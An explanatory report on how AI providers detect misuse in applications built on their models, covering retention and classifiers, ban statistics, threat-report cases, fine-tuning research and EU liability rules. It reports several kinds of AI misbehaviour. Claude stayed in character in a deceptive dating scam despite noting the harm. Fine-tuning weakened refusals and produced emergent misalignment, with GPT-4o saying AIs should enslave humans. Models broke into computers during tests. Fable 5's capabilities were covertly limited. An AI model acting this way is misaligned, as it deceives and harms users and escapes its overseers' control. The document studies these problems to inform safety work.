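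At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A company that builds a coding tool on Fable 5 would probably see it more often than one that summarises contracts. The rate may also have risen after 1 July, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a government order had forced it offline. Anthropic added a classifier against one newly discovered jailbreak, which stopped that technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

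### Thirty days of stored requests

A classifier that looks at one request at a time can't count how many alerts a user has triggered. Anthropic therefore began keeping all Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester notes that this overrode Anthropic's agreements with some business customers to keep none of their data. Those customers could keep their old terms only by staying on older models.

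Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of misuse that stored data can reveal. One is a user sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The other is a long campaign of spying or extortion in which each step may look ordinary. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. But a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations, for example when an automated system flags them, and a log they can't alter records each access.

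In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that retaining data "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company store their clients' information, even for a month. In September Anthropic offered a compromise, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The stored data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search it for signs of serious misuse, but they send their alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

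The arrangement suits the case the banks worry about most, in which a thief steals an employee's login and uses it to attack other companies, because the bank then has a strong reason to investigate. It is weaker when the customer itself misuses the model, because the alert goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers for all customers and can enforce its policy against them. It is less clear how much Anthropic could learn about a dishonest customer without reading the stored text.

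According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in November. Eligible customers could use the models with no retention until the new system was ready for them, but only for their "own internal business applications". That description fits a bank's in-house research tool but probably not the pharmacy's public assistant.

### What a provider can't see when a cloud platform hosts its model

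The software firm behind the pharmacy assistant rents its model through a cloud platform. The model provider may see none of the conversations, because the platform runs a copy of the model on its own computers.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs the largest such service, Bedrock, which offers models from many companies. Before Claude Fable 5, the text that customers sent to Claude on Bedrock stayed with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using the new model had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them.

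AWS has since changed this. It now stores Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days, searches it for abuse and may have its own staff read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS does not share the stored text with the companies that make the models. AWS's *Data retention* says such sharing is "not supported today", even for customers who still have the old setting switched on. The model provider still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS carries it out.

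How much text AWS keeps depends on the model. It can run Opus 4.8 without keeping any, and for most OpenAI models on Bedrock it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where, despite the name, Anthropic handles the stored data itself.

Hosting also narrows the provider's view across applications. If somebody uses the same trick in forty applications and twenty of them run on Bedrock, Anthropic has the text from at most twenty and AWS from the other twenty, so each has at most half the evidence of a pattern. AWS can ask customers to explain their use and can suspend their access, but Anthropic then relies on AWS, which earns money from those customers, to find violations of Anthropic's rules.

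### What the ban figures count

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the newest figures, for January to June 2026. Its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later edition of the same page give the earlier ones.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
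|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period. In the previous period, Anthropic had expanded its description of what it counts from violations of its usage policy to include violations of its terms of service and supported countries list. The wording then stayed the same, so that change can't explain the latest rise. Networks that create fake accounts in bulk are a likely cause, but the figures don't list those bans separately.

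Reversals grew even faster than bans, so the push to ban more accounts probably caught more innocent people. At least 42,000 accounts were reinstated. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. The true number is probably far lower, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

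More fundamentally, the table doesn't show what happens inside other companies' applications, because it counts a free chat account and a developer with a million users as one account each. The total would look the same whether Anthropic cut off a hundred harmful applications or none.

### What the threat reports add

Providers also publish descriptions of individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse.

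An entire application can be the problem. A Chinese studio, for example, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while it advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters that exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users paid for coins to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the rest of the service look genuine.

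The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. But in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared information with Apple, Google and other AI companies. Safety identifiers would not have helped, because the studio would have supplied them.

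In another case, in May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is not available, some of them at military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and its users continued to reach Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant any harm.

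Two other cases involved toxin research, and the classifier let most of it through by design. The work could lead to painkillers or to poisons, and Anthropic concedes that a classifier can't reliably detect which one a researcher intends. Anthropic concludes that only users it has vetted should have access to the most advanced biology features.

The report also describes a case of misuse that lasted roughly three weeks. Criminals who had broken into several companies stole API keys, the passwords that applications use to reach a model, and used one of them to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The provider saw this traffic coming from a legitimate customer's account.

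OpenAI's recent cases are less useful for judging how providers handle misuse inside other companies' applications. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts about data centres, electricity prices and American tariffs. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application, so OpenAI controls the accounts and can tell users apart without a developer's help. OpenAI observes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people behind such operations may use several companies' models at different stages. The dating studio did the same, with one provider's model for conversation and others for images and suggested replies, so each company saw only part of the operation.

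These reports are good evidence that providers find some serious misuse and act on it. They can't show how much misuse providers miss, because a provider can report only what it finds. The rise in bans can't show this either, because it could come from more misuse, better detection or both.

### The teddy bear that outsiders caught

In November 2025, researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, tested AI toys for children. One of them, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It explained how to light matches and talked at length about sexual fetishes, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*.

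OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. The company said in FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that its rules on minors apply to every developer that uses its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". But the public record of the case begins with PIRG's report, and if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the bear earlier, the company had not stopped it.

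A provider can be excused for missing this kind of misuse. A conversation about fetishes may be acceptable in an application for adults, and the text may not reveal that a child is listening unless the system prompt mentions a children's toy. Anyone holding the bear could see immediately that it was made for children. OpenAI gave up one chance to learn such things when it stopped reviewing applications in advance.

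The suspension also appears to have been short. FoloToy put its toys back on sale before the end of the month, and Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models that Kumma's owners could choose. Futurism concluded that the suspension appeared to be over, though the list of models doesn't prove that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, had already warned in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025) that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix".

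A test of a single toy can't show how often monitoring fails. To measure that, outsiders would have to send a known number of forbidden requests through ordinary applications and count how many the provider caught. The usage policies forbid customers from doing this without permission. PIRG could run its test because it examined a finished toy and needed no account with OpenAI.

### Enforcement that protects the business

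Providers use the same classifiers and bans against people who copy or resell their models. The September report accuses seven Chinese AI companies of *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers) without permission. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

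According to the report, some of these companies also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company exposed live passwords to Anthropic this way, believing the request had gone to Kimi. Developers who built on Kimi may therefore have depended on Anthropic, which has its own usage policy and monitoring, without knowing it. These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it has an obvious interest in making them.

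Anthropic makes the same safety argument against copying that OpenAI makes for its ban on training rival models. Its commercial interest is just as plain, since a competitor that copies Claude saves much of the cost of building its own model. Anthropic also has mixed motives for acting against resellers. Some resellers record what their users type and sell the transcripts to AI companies, so shutting them down protects those users as well as Anthropic's income.

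Anthropic's ban on routing requests through consumer subscriptions affects coding tools and third-party agents. A subscriber pays by the month, while an API customer pays for each token, so an agent that runs day and night on a subscription can cost Anthropic a lot of money without endangering anyone. The ban could also help with safety, because misuse is harder for a provider to recognise when it doesn't know which product it is serving.

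Sometimes a business or access rule serves the same purpose as a safety rule. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't support, not for their questions about toxins. Their location was much easier to establish than their intent. The ban figures don't distinguish cases like these from bans on ordinary customers who lived in unsupported countries.

Safety and competitive motives were hardest to tell apart in a dispute over Fable 5 itself, because limits on AI development could slow both dangerous research and Anthropic's competitors. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" after learning that it had limited the model's abilities without telling them. Anthropic backed down within days of the launch. Hiding the limits was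 worse than openly blocking requests, because a developer who sees an error message can appeal or switch to another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend a week looking for the fault in their own code.

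## What happens to a model's safeguards when a customer fine-tunes it?

Fine-tuning, unlike warnings, classifiers and bans, changes the model itself. It trains a finished model further on new examples, which alters the model's weights and can therefore change which requests the model refuses.

Suppose the software firm behind the pharmacy assistant has 2,000 old chats in which pharmacists gave short, clear answers, and it wants the model to answer the same way. If a provider hosts the model, the firm uploads the chats and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The firm then gets a new model name to use in its requests, but never handles the weights. If the firm has downloaded an open-weight model, it can do the training itself.

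### How harmless examples can change a refusal

Each training example consists of a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the developer wants. Fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible. If θ stands for the original weights and p for the probability that the model gives an answer, the training minimises the sum, over all the examples, of

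−log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

The training software takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to adjust each weight to make the answers in them slightly more likely, applies the adjustments, and moves on to the next batch.

For the pharmacy, the sum covers 2,000 chats about medicines. It doesn't measure how the model responds to a request for help with fraud, so nothing in the training preserves that response. The weights that produce an answer about sleeping tablets also help to produce refusals, so training can change refusals as a side effect. Many developers save money with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Refusals can still weaken, because the add-on affects the model's answers to every request.

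The finding comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

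| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of response to nearly one in three harmful requests, up from about one in eighteen. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further, so a developer who picks poor settings can lose more of them even with the same training data.

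### Why refusals weaken

Training on a useful task may push the weights partly in the same direction as training on harmful answers would. Suppose a model had only two weights, and training on harmful answers would increase the first while training on the task increased both. The increases in the first weight would add up over many steps of task training, moving the model toward harmful behavior even though nobody intended it.

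In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for this drift in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a "danger direction". Then they trained the original model on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured at each step how far its weights had moved in that direction. The distance grew throughout, and the model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

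The score dropped only from 5 to 4 early on, when most of the drift happened, then collapsed later, as the drift was slowing down. A developer who tested the model partway through might have concluded that it was safe. The experiment shows that drift and the loss of safety went together, but not why harmless examples push the weights in that direction.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute the loss of safeguards to forgetting. Neural networks often lose an earlier skill, in this case refusing harmful requests, when they learn a new one. The usual remedy is to include some of the earlier training examples in the new training. The most effective version they tried stores safety examples and the safe model's original output scores for them, then trains the customer's model to match those scores. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced compliance with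 harmful requests when three families of open-weight models were fine-tuned on maths, sentiment and coding tasks.

Qi and colleagues had tried a simpler version, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Adding 500 of them to the Alpaca dataset cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better. Replaying safety examples clearly helps, but that doesn't prove that the model loses its safeguards by forgetting them. The examples would also help if the cause were drift in the model's weights, because training on them would pull the weights back.

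A third explanation is that some harmless training examples are, to the model, similar to harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected such examples and found that training on them weakened safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues propose that the subject of an example matters less than the behaviour it reverses. If a model at first refuses a harmless question and the example trains it to answer, the model may learn more generally to answer where it used to refuse.

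The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of harmless examples, which the model initially refused 94% and 91% of the time. The model could learn to answer the first set by picking up a superficial rule, and after training on it, the model complied with only 5% of harmful test requests. The second set offered no such shortcut, and the model complied with 69% after training on it. Examples without a shortcut did little damage if the model had rarely refused them before training. The researchers ran each condition once, so the large gap is more reliable than the exact figures. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their experiments, and they note that some supposedly harmless datasets from earlier work contain examples that content filters flag.

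The result matters for the pharmacy because a cautious model may refuse reasonable questions about how many sleeping tablets to take. That may be why the software firm wants to fine-tune it, and the pharmacists' old answers would then train it to answer questions it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues built their examples to have this effect, so their study doesn't show how often customers' real data does the same.

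### What happened in hundreds of tuned models

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how much the effect of fine-tuning on safeguards varies. They trained six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 questions and answers, which they had checked for safety-related content. They used the English originals and translations into eight other languages. Repeated runs with different settings produced 351 tuned models, which they compared with the six original models on 440 requests that a safe model should refuse.

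The same training examples had very different effects on different models. Gemma's 1-billion-weight model often complied with twice as many harmful requests after training. The smallest Qwen model mostly complied with fewer, possibly because the training had damaged its overall ability. Changes in a model's ability did not reliably predict changes in its safety, so a developer can't conclude from good performance on the job that the safeguards survived.

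The language used for fine-tuning also made a large difference. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, though from a low base. Yet fine-tuning it in languages other than English generally made it comply less in English, so a firm that tested only in English would have thought the model had become safer. The main experiments used fairly aggressive training settings, but gentler settings also changed the models' safety.

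The models in that study came from a laboratory. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead examined models that other people had tuned and published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by keyword, scored their documentation and manually chose a small, varied set. The sample therefore favours well-documented models. It also deliberately includes some models whose makers had trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals, so it can't show how safe a typical download is.

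The eight models counted as derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored on average 4.9 points below Meta's instruction-trained version on a 100-point safety scale. One of the eight is actually the raw model from which Meta made that version, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. The four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B showed no average loss of safety, but they did about 20 points worse on a measure of needless refusals. One of them, tuned to call software functions, gained 18 points on safety but did 30 points worse on needless refusals. A pharmacy assistant built on that model would be very safe, but it would refuse so many harmless requests that few customers could use it.

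Some individual results are odd. A Llama derivative whose maker had removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, while a coding model based on Qwen lost 13.5. With so few models, the averages depend heavily on which ones Han and Takahashi chose, so the sample is better evidence that a model's label is a poor guide to its safety than it is for the averages.

### When narrow training makes a model bad in general

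A fine-tuned model can also misbehave while it still refuses harmful requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The fine-tuned model also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and stated that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

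The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for a security class. They suspect the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers, since secretly giving people flawed code seems malicious, while supplying it on request seems helpful.

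*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why the behaviour spreads. A model can learn to misbehave on only one task, but misbehaving everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution for training to reach. Experts surveyed before the results were known did not predict that the behaviour would spread.

Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusals. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and that models trained to drop their refusals did not become broadly malicious. A safety test containing only harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

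The pharmacy's firm has some reason to worry, because other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice. But their datasets were full of bad advice, whereas the firm's old chats would probably contain a few honest mistakes. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, the misaligned models also tended to become incoherent, which would make the problem easier to notice.

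### Do results from small models apply to large ones?

The recent studies of refusals used models far smaller than the ones most businesses rent, and the evidence on whether larger models keep their safeguards better is mixed. In the multilingual study, models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally changed less than those with 1 billion or fewer. In the 2023 results, however, fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo more than those of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Emergent misalignment gets worse as models become more capable, from nearly absent in weaker models to about 20% of answers in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

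Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the safeguards of large hosted models too, but the percentages from small models don't show how much a large one would change. The provider's training method and any safety examples it mixes in could matter as much as size. Outsiders also can't easily settle the question by repeating the 2023 experiment, because OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

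### What a provider can check

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can step in before the training, after it and whenever someone uses the tuned model.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks its use if too many responses are harmful in one of those four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have Microsoft's permission to loosen other filters.

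Scanning the training data does little to prevent accidental damage, because harmless examples contain nothing to flag. Attackers have also got training data past such screening. Testing the tuned model is more useful because it checks the result, but it can find only the problems it tests for. Microsoft's four categories, for example, do not include malware or fraud, two of the areas where safeguards weakened most in 2023.

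OpenAI also tests tuned models by category and blocks any model that fails too many examples in one category. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* tells customers to run their own tests. The pharmacy's tests should include questions about overdoses in every language its customers use, since no provider's general test will check whether the assistant still sends people to a pharmacist.

These tests can also fail harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed, although the same training data had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

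Fine-tuning doesn't change the third control, the provider's separate classifier. In one of its hosted services, Microsoft doesn't let customers download the models they have tuned, so the models stay on systems where Microsoft can keep its filters in place.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after training on Alpaca, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful responses:

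| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses from the model | 550 | 3,180 |
| Harmful responses that reach a user | about 28 | about 159 |

The classifier keeps the number of harmful responses fairly low, but nearly six times as many get through as before. The real figure could be higher if the classifier and the tuned model have trouble with the same requests. A firm that tunes an open-weight model on its own computers has only the filters it adds itself, and EU law may treat the firm as a provider if it changes the model enough.

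### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers upload data and start the training themselves. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out three dates:

- On 7 May 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- After 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job.

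Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. But a customer who discovers a safety problem after January won't be able to retrain the model on OpenAI's service. The customer will have to rely on prompts and filters or move to another model.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. The company wrote that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. These reasons are practical, and there is no need to read a hidden safety motive into them.

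The closure may still affect safety, but what customers do instead will probably matter more. If the pharmacy's firm puts a dozen good pharmacist answers in the system prompt, it can get much of the style it wanted without changing the model's safety training. If it tunes an open-weight model instead, it loses OpenAI's tests and classifiers.

Sawers reported in May that firms that still wanted a hosted service could tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI platform, or Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Open-weight models can still be tuned with techniques such as LoRA. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who argues that a few specialist firms, such as makers of coding tools, are training models more than ever, while almost everyone else has moved to prompts, tools and tests.

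Some OpenAI models also remained open to fine-tuning outside OpenAI's service. Microsoft advertised itself as the only company that would offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026, for customers who had started by the end of March. It planned to keep the tuned models running until 31 March 2027. That April, Microsoft (2026) also let customers fine-tune o4-mini, another OpenAI model, from more than a dozen cloud regions. A few weeks later, OpenAI began turning away new customers from its own fine-tuning service.

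## Who is legally responsible when an application causes harm?

When an application gives a harmful answer, a regulator can punish a company that neglected a duty, and the injured person can sue for compensation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for every company in the supply chain, while a separate directive covers compensation for defective products. The United States has no comparable federal law. American courts mostly apply general rules on negligence and defective products, and some states have added narrower laws.

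### The roles in the EU AI Act

The Act uses "provider" for two different companies. The company that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of the model, and the company that builds a product on it is the provider of an AI system.

| Role in the Act | In the pharmacy example | Main duties | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model provider | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | Yes, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
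| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Model provider, if its model is among the most advanced | All of the above, plus testing, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | Yes, with the same exception |
| Provider of an AI system | Software firm | Make sure people know they are talking to an AI; much more if the system is high-risk | Disclosure yes, high-risk duties no |
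| Deployer | Pharmacy chain | Label deepfakes; if the system is high-risk, follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs | Labelling yes, high-risk duties no |

Most of the demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. These are regulated products that need outside certification, and systems for eight listed areas such as recruitment and education. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked through the rules with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The provider of a recruitment tool has to manage risks, check its data, document the system, keep records, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and make the tool accurate and secure. The provider must show that it meets all of these requirements even if the tool runs on another company's model.

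The pharmacy's assistant may not be high-risk, because explaining a leaflet isn't one of the eight areas. But if the software firm markets it as a way to work out a patient's dose, it probably becomes a medical device, which is high-risk if it needs outside certification. A pharmacy chain that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name becomes its provider and takes on the duties the software firm would otherwise have.

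### What a model provider must tell the companies that build on it

A model provider has to give these companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. An annex to the Act lists the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the usage policy, the model's design and size, how much text it can take in, what a developer needs to connect to it, and where its training data came from. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to answer further requests for information, normally within 14 days. Free and open-source models are exempt from the Act's duty to share this information unless they pose systemic risk.

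For the software firm, the list is useful but quite general. The firm will learn how long a leaflet the model can read, but not necessarily how often the model ignores one. The provider may never have measured that, and the Act lets it protect trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues worry that such gaps could leave the maker of a high-risk system unable to gather the evidence it needs, especially when the model is closed.

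### When a downstream company becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company further down the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company could easily do the last by accident. For example, a hospital becomes a provider if it uses a general chat assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

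The original provider must then provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which a sentence in its terms can do.

A different test decides when somebody who fine-tunes a model becomes a *model* provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computation that went into training the original. A common estimate of that computation is

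6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm trains it on 2,000 pharmacist chats, which contain about a million tokens, and goes through them three times.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³
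- The firm's training: 6 × 8 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷

The firm would have to do well over a million times as much training to become a model provider. If it can't find out how much computation the original model's training took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even a company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification.

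It makes sense to spare small firms the paperwork required of a company that trains models from scratch, but the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety. In experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, fine-tuning on a thousand harmless questions and answers was enough to weaken the safeguards of some small models. A firm that fine-tunes its own model this way stays far below the threshold, so the model rules don't require it to test the model again. If its application isn't high-risk, the system rules don't either.

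### What the EU has enforced so far

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who haven't consented, effective 2 December 2026.

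The rules for model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

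The AI Office also enforces the disclosure rules and bans for applications made by the same company as the underlying model, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. National authorities handle most other applications. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while a national authority oversees the pharmacy's assistant, even if both run on the same model. The Commission has also opened a channel for developers to report model providers they believe are breaking the rules. It promises confidentiality, but a small firm may still hesitate to report the company its product depends on.

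The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported.

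In October the Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests that summer. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported on 5 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Act's scope is disputed because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and Huxiu points out that OpenAI's model was still in internal testing. These inquiries concern what the models did in the companies' own tests, so they will reveal little about who is legally responsible for harm caused by a customer's application.

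### Compensation for defective software in the EU

The AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The most important EU law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes three relevant changes.

The directive treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm, and that the defect caused the harm. Harm means death, physical or psychological injury, damage to private property, or loss of private data, so a company can't use the directive to recover lost profits.

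Second, if a defective component makes the whole product defective, the directive holds the component's maker liable alongside the product's maker. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. A general-purpose model inside an application looks very much like a component. The model provider can avoid liability if it shows that the defect came from the application's design or from the developer's instructions.

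Third, it makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must consider both how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after it goes on sale.

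Liability for wrong advice is less clear, though. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong sentence about sleeping tablets is just information. The better argument is probably that the software that produced the sentence is defective, but no court has settled the question.

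A directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and those are also due by 9 December. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts must apply the old national law, interpreting it as far as possible to match the new rules. The Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still follow each country's own law.

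### How American courts have treated suppliers

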